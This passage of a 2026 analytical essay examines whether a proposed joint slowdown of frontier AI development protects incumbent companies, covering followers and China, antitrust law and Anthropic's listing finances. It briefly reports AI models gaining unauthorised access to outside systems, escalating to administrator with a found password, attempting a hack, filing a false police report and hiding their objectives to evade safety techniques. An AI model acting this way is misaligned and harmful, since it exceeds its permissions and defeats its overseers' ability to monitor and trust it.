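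The speed limit is therefore close to the "leaders only" row of the table, the worst one for incumbents, but its effect would be much weaker than the halving in the example. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the limit in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In that forecast, a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months, because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. A follower seven months behind that kept its own pace might recover four of those months, but it would not overtake the leaders.

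Another indication of the limit's size comes from a METR report that Anthropic commissioned. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they used to in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". On those figures, removing all AI help would reduce the company's speed from 2 times its old rate to 1.2 times, a cut of 40%. A waiting period should slow it by less, because it takes away only the newest model, and only for a couple of months. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the 80%.

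With that acceleration, the leaders could slow down together and still extend their lead, even if no one else were restrained. Dean Ball, who signed the July employees' letter, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", according to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Suppose AI help would take the leaders from 14 points a year to 28, and they agree to hold themselves to 20. A follower still gaining 14 would fall another 6 points behind each year. But followers can also use AI, including the leaders' published products, to speed up their own research, so they would probably not stay at 14.

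Thresholds work differently because the leader reaches them first. Suppose the next one lies 7 points above the leaders' best model, and meeting its safety standard takes a year's work that a company can start only once it reaches the threshold. At 14 points a year, the leaders reach it after six months and may continue after 18. A follower that starts 7 points behind them reaches it after 12 months and, if it does the same year of work, may continue after 24, still six months behind the leaders.

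The ranking then depends on how quickly each company can do the safety work. If the leaders publish their methods and the follower needs only six months, they all proceed together. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on this kind of borrowing. He writes that other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone has published them. If the follower has few safety researchers and needs eighteen months, it ends up a year behind. Such a rule would favour companies with a large safety staff, a description that fits Anthropic better than most latecomers. A Chinese lab not bound by the law would reach the threshold after a year, while the leaders were still waiting for permission, and would pass them without stopping.

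### "Without sacrificing commercial advantage"

Critics could point to Amodei's September essay, which said that frontier developers could slow down together and keep both their commercial advantage and the American lead. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and had just reported two profitable quarters in a row. On this view, the leader was proposing that everyone keep their current places. Trent says in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that the word "frontier" in the proposal "functions like a moat".

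Amodei does not say whose commercial advantage he means, or over whom. The sentence is about frontier developers as a group, so it may mean only that none of them would fall behind the others. That would be an ordinary condition for an agreement, since a company will not sign a deal if it expects to lose its position as a result, and a government will not support one if it expects the country to lose its lead. Arms control treaties depend on the same kind of reassurance, a comparison Amodei makes himself. The phrase could also mean an advantage over companies outside the agreement, which the leaders can keep only if those companies slow down too, or if the slowdown is too mild to matter.

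The November essay makes the first reading easier to believe, but hardly more comforting to latecomers. Amodei writes that a company's example on safety works better "if you are the leading company", because a leader has more influence on others, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's wish to lead is therefore part of its published case for existing. The September sentence adds little evidence about motive, since Amodei had never hidden that wish, and someone who truly feared the technology could want to lead for that reason. It does confirm that latecomers should not expect the plan to help them catch up.

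### China and the controls on followers

In Washington, the most common objection to pacing was that China would gain from it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent insisted on staying ahead. Amodei agreed that this was the "toughest dilemma" in the plan.

The objection that Chinese labs would keep their pace while American labs slowed down conflicts with the charge that pacing protects incumbents, because the American labs would be giving up their lead. Both could be right if they are about different followers, for example if a slowdown let Chinese labs catch up but protected the leaders from American start-ups.

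The charge becomes consistent again if something restrains the followers separately. Chinese commentators saw this sooner than most. Qi (2026) pointed out in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a 16 September report in the state-run Global Times, that Amodei had also asked Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and crack down on distillation by Chinese labs. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the paper that leaders who are struggling to keep their lead naturally "want everyone else to slow down". Ma added that each company wanted the others to slow down but none really would. The paper has an obvious interest, but its version of the charge includes a reason why the followers would not simply catch up, which most Korean and American versions lack.

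Export controls and measures against distillation slow a follower in different ways. Export controls limit its computing power, which makes it harder to run experiments, train larger models and serve many customers. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power for AI as China, so even if their models were equally good, it could still run about nine times as much AI. Measures against distillation limit what a follower can learn from the leaders' models, usually by opening false accounts and collecting the models' answers to difficult questions. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) wants Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the government to put the Chinese labs involved on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to a foreign firm.

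Hansen argues that this would buy time to develop American models safely. That depends on American companies using the time that way, which her proposed measures do not require. On their own, those measures belong in the last row of the table, where the rules hold back the followers but not the leaders.

A sincere slowdown needs these controls as well. In the original example, leaders who slow down alone have a year before the follower catches up. They make 7 points of progress in that year, which would have taken six months at full speed. They therefore gain six months for safety work, which equals their original lead but is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. If controls cut the follower from 14 points a year to 10, it closes the gap by only 3 points a year and needs 28 months to catch up. In that time the leaders make the progress that would have taken 14 months at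 full speed, so they gain 14 months. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety plans are inadequate, but he agrees with Amodei that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. In November, Amodei specifically asked for three chip bills, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Parrack goes further, arguing that pacing might slow the United States little or not at all. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might avoid some of that. American labs also have so much more computing power that they could use twice as much for research as Chinese labs do, extend their lead, and devote the rest to safety and running existing models. But Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can distil the models or steal their weights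 overnight, and doubts that the labs are on course to secure themselves against a foreign state. If that is right, slowing down to improve security would protect both the public and the companies' position, so concern for either would lead to the same policy.

Amodei could support controls on followers out of self-interest or sincere worry, so his support is weak evidence of which one motivated him. The order of events is slightly better evidence. Anthropic was already urging tighter export controls in July, two months before the essay, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. The company had raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June, so it was not asking for restraint only from others. Still, a safety plan that gives up some of the lead needs to protect what remains, and campaigning to extend the lead goes further than the plan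 requires.

Events since then most resemble the last row. Ahmed describes Chinese labs as under heavy pressure from export controls and the campaign against distillation. The speed limit and the thresholds are still proposals, and the leaders' own restraint is voluntary. The leaders could therefore end up with no binding limit on themselves while their followers are restrained, which is the outcome that favours them most. This is weak evidence of a scheme by the companies, because the government that enforces the controls rejected pacing and has its own reasons for wanting to stay ahead of China.

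Korean developers are in a better position than the ladder image suggests. The controls target China, and Amodei's two principles would let a company well behind the frontier work at full speed, so it could gain ground if the leaders slowed down. The controls pose a less direct risk. If they succeeded, Chinese open-weight models would improve more slowly, and a Korean start-up that builds its products on those models would fall behind along with its supplier.

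## Whether a joint slowdown breaks competition law

A joint slowdown would let the leading AI companies spend less to stay ahead, and it might harm their customers. An ordinary cartel agrees to raise prices or sell less, but rivals can do similar harm by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, even if prices stay the same. Suppose competition would have produced a better model in January, and an agreement delays it until July. If the better model is worth an extra $5 a month to each subscriber, each loses $30, and 10 million subscribers lose $300 million in total.

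Competition authorities have pursued carmakers over agreements to limit technical development. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American manufacturers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The equipment the carmakers held back would have protected the public. The AI companies say public protection is their reason for holding back capabilities, but that difference helps them less in court than one might expect.

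### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They live in Florida and California (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*).

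The case, Buist v. Anthropic, rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs want an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages, which are three times the loss they can prove.

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. In their words, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite the July employees' letter, whose signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and a statement by Chris Lehane of OpenAI, a few days after the essay, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. As Stan notes, the plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential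 witnesses.

The harm the plaintiffs allege is that a paid subscription becomes less valuable when the product improves more slowly than it would have under competition. They do not accuse the companies of faking their fears or object to any company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. He shares Amodei's fear, or at least his language, and concludes that the companies should not be making those agreements.

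None of the four companies had commented when Huamani's report appeared the next day. The case is still at an early stage. Defendants who waive formal service have 60 days to answer a complaint or ask the judge to dismiss it, and arguments over dismissal often take months more. A decision before 2027 on whether the case can go ahead would therefore be quick.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 does not apply to a company that slows down by its own decision, even if its rivals then do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), subscribers sued regional telephone companies that had all stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim because each company could have made that choice independently. Plaintiffs have to offer facts that make an actual agreement plausible.

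The Buist plaintiffs can point to more than parallel behaviour, since Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei by name within hours. But to prove an agreement they must show "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", as the Supreme Court put it in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), and the September statements contain little that anyone could commit to. No executive named a rate of progress, a date or a model to hold back. Musk's endorsement was three words long, and Hassabis said that the details needed working through. Anthropic and OpenAI did make matching promises to admit evaluators, but those promises restrict neither company's output.

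The private talks matter more. In *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, Hetzscholdt (2026) published ChatGPT-5.6's analysis of the complaint. One of the defendants makes that model. According to the analysis, the plaintiffs allege that a working group had existed since July, and SpaceXAI appears less closely connected to it than the other three companies. The group could have discussed incident reports and testing without discussing speed.

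If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand emails, meeting agendas and release plans. Those documents could also show whether executives talked about latecomers or share prices when discussing a slowdown, which would be far better evidence of motive than anything now public.

Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a waiver, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Stan reports that the plaintiffs also use this exchange as evidence. They interpret the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

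This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company that asks whether something is lawful may be planning to stay within the law. Altman also claimed less than the plaintiffs suggest. He said OpenAI could "begin the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption, which most naturally refers to showing that its systems are safe. OpenAI can do much of that work without agreeing with other companies on how fast to develop AI.

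A public proposal can cause legal trouble even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Valassis's chief executive had used a call with analysts to tell a rival how their price war might end. The commission brought the case under its own statute, which private plaintiffs cannot use. A chief executive who publicly proposes that rivals compete less therefore takes some legal risk, though Amodei's essay was also a request to the government, which carries much less.

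### Safety as a defence

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the outcome will depend on what kind of agreement it was. Courts condemn price fixing, and agreements to cut output that serve no wider cooperation, without considering justifications. They judge most other cooperation under the rule of reason. Plaintiffs first show harm to competition, then defendants show a benefit to competition, and plaintiffs can answer that the companies could have achieved the benefit in a less harmful way. Courts would almost certainly apply the rule of reason to a shared method of testing whether agents can escape, but they might not apply it to a bare promise to release models less often.

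In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an argument similar to the companies' natural defence that the slowdown makes AI safer. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price for a job. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Court answered that the rule of reason does not allow a defence "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". It said Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and anyone who thought competition dangerous in a particular industry had to persuade Congress.

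Amodei's argument is close to the engineers', because he thinks competition pushes companies to build AI faster than they can make it safe. His lawyers could say that customers want reliable AI and that common standards help them buy it with confidence. A court could weigh that benefit to competition. But the catastrophe Amodei describes would mostly hurt people who aren't customers, and a court applying the rule of reason can give little weight to harm to them. So the case for slowing down, even if sincere, helps less in court the more it depends on danger to the public.

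Judges have reason to be wary, because companies have used safety arguments against competitors before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit faced new competition from plastic pipe. A private association was about to approve plastic in its model electrical code, which many American governments adopted as law. The steel companies recruited new members to pack the annual meeting and defeated the proposal by 394 votes to 390. They had argued that plastic pipe could give off toxic fumes in a fire, which may have been a real concern. The Supreme Court still upheld the verdict a plastic manufacturer had won, because people with an economic interest in the result had decided the matter among themselves. An AI standards body run by the frontier companies would need rules to prevent that kind of vote.

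### Asking the government together

Companies have much more freedom when they lobby the government. The Noerr–Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, protects joint lobbying from liability under the Sherman Act.

*Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) concerned railways that had run a publicity campaign against long-distance trucks and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier loads. George Stigler later used the same contest over truck weights to test his theory of regulation. The Supreme Court held that the railways could campaign together for such a result even if they meant to hurt the truckers.

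*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) is even closer to the charge against the AI companies. Large coal producers and a miners' union had allegedly pressed the Labor Department for a higher minimum wage at companies selling coal to a federal power agency. Small mines could not easily afford that wage. This is a textbook case of raising rivals' costs, but the Court held that such lobbying was lawful even if it was meant to eliminate competition.

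Much of what Sacks and others call regulatory capture would therefore be legal even if they proved it had happened. If Amodei had asked Congress for strict testing purely to burden start-ups, the Sherman Act would give them no remedy. Huamani reports that the Buist plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

The protection does not cover sham lobbying, such as filing baseless objections just to delay a competitor. It also does not cover a private agreement that companies carry out while they wait for the government to act, and a court may admit their lobbying as evidence of the agreement's purpose. Amodei's essay asked governments for rules, which is clearly protected, but it also asked rivals for cooperation, which may not be.

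If Congress ordered each company to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next, the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement, so they wouldn't need an antitrust exemption. The speed limit in Amodei's November essay would work this way. A private agreement to wait the same 60 days could expose the companies to treble damages under antitrust law.

### A waiver for safety talks

Amodei worded his request modestly. He wrote that the government could mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions, and that it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But the second step of his plan also includes limits on the rate of progress, and a waiver that covers only conversations would not allow the companies to agree on those limits. The table shows roughly what such a waiver would change.

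| What the rivals do | Without a waiver | With a waiver for safety talks |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby together for safety rules | Lawful | Lawful |
| Share incident reports and testing methods | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| Discuss which future capabilities need which safeguards | Risky if it reveals product plans | Lawful if the waiver covers the subject |
| Agree on a speed limit or release dates | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |
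| Agree on prices or divide up customers | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Congress wrote a similar waiver in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It let companies exchange information about computer threats without breaking antitrust law, but it did not protect price fixing or exchanges of information about future competitive plans. That last restriction would be awkward for AI companies, because it is hard to discuss how dangerous next year's models will be without discussing what each company expects to release.

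A bill of this type existed before the September call. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a July proposal from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, to exempt AI labs that share information about threats. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. An exemption for sharing threat information would cover a warning about a hacking method but not an agreement to delay a model.

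By October the companies seemed to want more than Amodei had described. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that they had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. If that is accurate, it supports the critics, because a broad exemption would protect the agreement itself as well as the talks. Without a law imposing the limits, only a broad exemption would have let the companies carry out all of Amodei's second step.

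Officials were hostile to either version. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give the most powerful companies in history such an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since a law might take years and a company worried about the next twelve months would want something sooner. But Ferguson's doubt had some basis, because a company content with public rules has less need of private ones and could have asked for an exemption that expired when the public rules took effect.

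The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether competing AI companies should get special protection if they agree to slow down for safety. Its report *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, gives their answers anonymously. The most common answer was that no exemption was needed but guidance from the authorities would help. One respondent, citing the engineers' case, opposed letting officials weigh lost competition against safety, because they might then have to weigh any other social goal that became fashionable. Another warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. Another thought it best to regulate developers in advance, which is closer to Amodei's November position than to Sacks's.

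Several of the experts favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. A letter would be quicker than a law and easier to withdraw. But it would not bind private plaintiffs, so a favourable letter could not have prevented the Buist lawsuit. A company could reasonably prefer an exemption for this reason.

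The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, under official supervision, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. But Trump would have to want such an agreement, and he had called the premise of the slowdown a conspiracy. No American measure would protect the companies in Europe, where the EU treaty's ban on cartels expressly mentions agreements that limit technical development.

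Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, is less hostile to the request but also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than one would think from the debate over an exemption.

### An innocent reason to ask

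Sacks told the companies to just agree among themselves, but a company lawyer would have advised against it. In the example at the start of this section, treble damages would turn a $300 million loss into a $900 million bill. Each member of an illegal agreement is liable for the whole sum and cannot make the others pay a share, so a company that joined reluctantly could owe all of it. Violating Section 1 is also a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors usually bring criminal charges only against secret cartels, but an executive about to sign a prospectus still has good reason to be careful.

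The companies also face legal pressure over safety. In November four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents in which AI models acted without human control, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A company could reduce both legal risks by slowing down alone, which the Buist plaintiffs would accept, but in a prisoner's dilemma even a sincere company has a reason not to. It might well ask the government for rules that bind everyone, or for permission to talk to its rivals, before risking an agreement with them.

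A company would ask for permission to coordinate whether it feared antitrust suits or wanted a cartel, so the request alone is not evidence of either motive. The scope of the request is more informative. Fear of antitrust suits explains asking for a waiver for safety talks, and even for a temporary exemption for a slowdown that officials supervise. It does not explain asking for rules that burden developers far behind the frontier, or for an exemption broad enough to let the companies set the pace without supervision.

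## Whether the slowdown call helped the share listings

If the September call made Anthropic's shares worth more, the company could have gained from it without any waiver or new law. Its November listing raised $93.5 billion, so a price 5% lower would have raised about $4.7 billion less. The Korean reporters and Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook suggested two ways the call might have helped. Slower development could cut training costs while existing models kept bringing in revenue, and a reputation for caution could make investors worry less about accidents and government crackdowns.

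### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, six weeks after Amodei's essay. Parekh cites the prospectus's revenue figures, which were $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that most of this, $72.4 billion, was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares. The notes rose in value as the company did, and accountants record that rise as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The operating loss, which excludes the charge, was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier.

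In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters it disclosed. Karpf had said the company was profitable for two quarters in a row, but it lost money in the first quarter even by its own adjusted measure, which excludes share-based pay and charitable gifts.

Anthropic made that profit even though its computing costs quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Its revenue grew almost fifteenfold over the same period. By Parekh's figures, the company spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue at the start of 2025 and 48 cents by the middle of 2026.

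The September call came too late to affect these accounts, which stop at the end of June. The third quarter ended only 18 days after the essay. Anthropic gave investors a preliminary revenue figure for that quarter, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report for the margin.

| 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating margin | Adjusted operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
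| First quarter | $4.7 billion | −13% | −$0.6 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 19% | $2.2 billion |
| Third quarter | $16.8 billion | 11% | $1.8 billion |

Buyers therefore saw profits fall in the quarter of the call. A company that wanted a slowdown to improve its accounts before a November listing would have needed to start it at least two quarters earlier. In June, Anthropic did suggest a pause, but only if its peers agreed and someone could enforce it.

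Buyers also pay for future profits, so an expected saving might still have mattered to them. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called training and running models "a really big upfront cost" in an interview quoted in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026). If half of the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter went on training, a slowdown that halved training spending would save the company $1.4 billion a quarter. Its operating profit would rise from about $1 billion to $2.4 billion.

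The critics are right that spending less on training could save an AI company a lot of money. But a careful investor would not pay much more for its shares as a result, because the company would be raising this year's profit by cutting work on its next product.

### Contracts that a slowdown would not cancel

Anthropic could not have saved most of that money quickly anyway. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in seven computing contracts and reports that 70% of it, or $441 billion, is "non-cancellable", so the company has to pay that part whether or not it uses the computers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives a total of $750 billion and Parekh about $800 billion, presumably because they include more of the agreements.

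Under such a contract, less training frees up chips without reducing the bill. If a company pays $100 million a month for chips and uses half of them for training, halving its training would leave a quarter of its chips idle and the bill still at $100 million. The company would gain only if customers paid to use the idle chips. Anthropic might well find those customers, since it admits that it underestimated its computing needs in the past. Higher sales would then improve its accounts, which is a better argument than the one about lower costs that Kwon reported for Yonhap.

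But Anthropic also needs fast growth to pay for the computing it has already ordered. Its leases on Google's chips run for five years. If all $441 billion fell due evenly over five years, it would owe $88 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to only $67 billion a year. Mills reports that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. A slowdown that reduced sales growth would therefore be dangerous for Anthropic.

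Whether a slowdown would hurt a company's sales growth depends on what its rivals do. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the weaker growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its competitors', though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. If he is right, existing models stop attracting customers within months of a rival releasing something better, so a slowdown would help a company's accounts only if its rivals slowed down too.

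OpenAI had heavier losses to reduce. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, summarises OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. It lost about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic did no better that year, with an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. But its revenue then grew rapidly.

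A slowdown that began in September 2026 could affect several quarters of OpenAI's accounts before a listing in 2027. The argument about accounts therefore fits OpenAI's timetable better than Anthropic's, although Anthropic's chief executive called for the slowdown.

### How safety affects what shares are worth

Shareholders gain from a safety commitment if it makes a large loss, such as one caused by an accident, less likely. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One became an administrator with a password it had found, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. A worse incident could drive customers away quickly. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so sales could fall sharply if just one of them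 suspended Claude.

People harmed in an accident could also sue. Anthropic warns that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Shareholders would then bear the uninsured losses, up to the whole value of the company. Even shareholders who cared only about money would therefore benefit from anything that made such an accident less likely, such as evaluators who spotted a dangerous model in time.

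Governments can restrict a company with little warning, as the US government did with Anthropic. In February, Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic's caution led to the restriction in this dispute, whereas Rolfes's argument assumes that a cautious company faces less risk of this kind.

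Critics seldom mention the effect on staff. Anthropic tells investors that employees who joined because of its safety mission may leave if they think it has abandoned that mission. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September and may be valued at $1.5 trillion or more, which is roughly $280 million per employee. Losing a few dozen leading researchers could cost shareholders far more than a team of evaluators does.

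Warning about a danger is different from reducing it, and can create a legal problem. If Claude later did serious harm, the victims' lawyers could quote Amodei's essays as proof that he had known the risk. In a prospectus, however, leaving out a warning is riskier than including it, because shareholders can sue a company that omitted an important risk it knew about. Lawyers therefore include as much as they can. Mills reports 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus and 15,600 in Meta's. Readers can't infer much from these warnings about how frightened the executives are, since they would have had to include them however they felt.

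### What Anthropic told investors about pacing

The warnings are alarming if taken at face value. Anthropic writes that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some people inside the company share this concern. It says its models have gotten better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they are aligned. "This is not an ordinary technology risk," one expert said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

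Mowshowitz read the same prospectus and thought it played the danger down. He said Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can, and understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The journalists were struck by warnings that no other company makes, while Mowshowitz was comparing the prospectus with what Anthropic says elsewhere. If he is right, the company's managers and their advisers thought talk of catastrophe would put buyers off, which counts against the claim that the September essay was written to attract them.

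Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators but says the other pacing measures have to apply across the industry. An investor could reasonably conclude that the company would not give up its place in the market to slow down. He also describes the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The speed limit Amodei proposed in November would restrict this process. If it applied to every frontier company, Anthropic might keep its place, but the growth its shareholders are paying for would come later.

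Anthropic also acknowledges that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), which quotes no dollar estimate. Enforcing its own rules is also expensive. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, that would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion.

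Shareholders have little power to change any of this, because the seven co-founders hold a special class of shares that will let them largely run the company indefinitely. An investor who thinks Amodei will sacrifice too much for safety cannot expect to outvote him and can only offer less for the shares.

### Lower risk against slower growth

A simple formula shows how these effects pull against each other. Suppose a company will pay its owners $1 next year and the payment then grows at a rate g every year. An investor who wants a yearly return of r will pay 1/(1 + r) today for a dollar that arrives in a year. The payments are then worth 1/(1 + r) + (1 + g)/(1 + r)² and so on. As long as r is larger than g, the sum comes to 1/(r − g), so for any starting payment:

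value = next year's cash flow / (r − g)

If investors want a 12% annual return and expect cash flow to grow 8% a year indefinitely, the shares are worth 1/(0.12 − 0.08), or 25 times next year's cash flow. If safety commitments lead them to accept 11.5%, the multiple rises to 28.6, a gain of 14%. The return they require would fall by roughly this much if they thought the yearly chance of a disaster wiping out the company had dropped by half a percentage point.

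If the same commitments also reduce growth to 7%, the multiple falls to 22.2, 11% below its starting value. Savings on training could make up the difference if they raised next year's cash flow by an eighth.

That case assumes that growth stays lower forever, which is harsher than Amodei's proposal of an extra year or two for alignment work. If cash flow stayed flat for two years and then grew at 8% again, the multiple would be 24.7, almost the same as at the start.

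| | Return investors want | Growth | Multiple of next year's cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 12% | 8% | 25.0 |
| Less risk, same growth | 11.5% | 8% | 28.6 |
| Less risk, slower growth for good | 11.5% | 7% | 22.2 |
| Less risk, two years without growth | 11.5% | 8% after the standstill | 24.7 |

These rates are invented, and no constant rate describes a company whose revenue grew fourteenfold in a year. But the formula shows why a sincere slowdown is a doubtful way to raise a share price, since investors' worries have to fall by at least as much as their hopes for growth.

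Shareholders do best when investors believe a company's safety promises but do not expect it to slow down, and the charge is most plausible when it rests on that combination. Embedded evaluators fit this version of the charge well, because they cost Anthropic very little and do not slow development by themselves. A call for a joint slowdown would also fit if the caller expected governments to reject it, though nobody has produced evidence that Amodei expected that.

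### From the filings to the first trades

Both companies began the listing process in June. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. The announcement was short and stated that it was not an offer to sell securities, because American law limits what a company may say to promote its shares before registering them. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentioned the filing alongside the pause that Anthropic suggested three days later, and referred to the old complaint of "doom marketing".

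OpenAI submitted its own draft on 8 June. The same day, Altman and Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organisation with the power to slow frontier development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. The article's charitable reading is that the companies want guardrails that would apply equally to their competitors. Its less charitable reading is that the policy papers are "reputational insurance" and cost nothing to publish. OpenAI's last private valuation was $852 billion, and Anthropic's was $965 billion.

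The New York Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering delaying its listing because of its valuation. By early September, OpenAI was clearly behind Anthropic in preparing to list. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, published about ten days before the essay, reported that Anthropic might release its prospectus as soon as the following week and that OpenAI was at an earlier stage.

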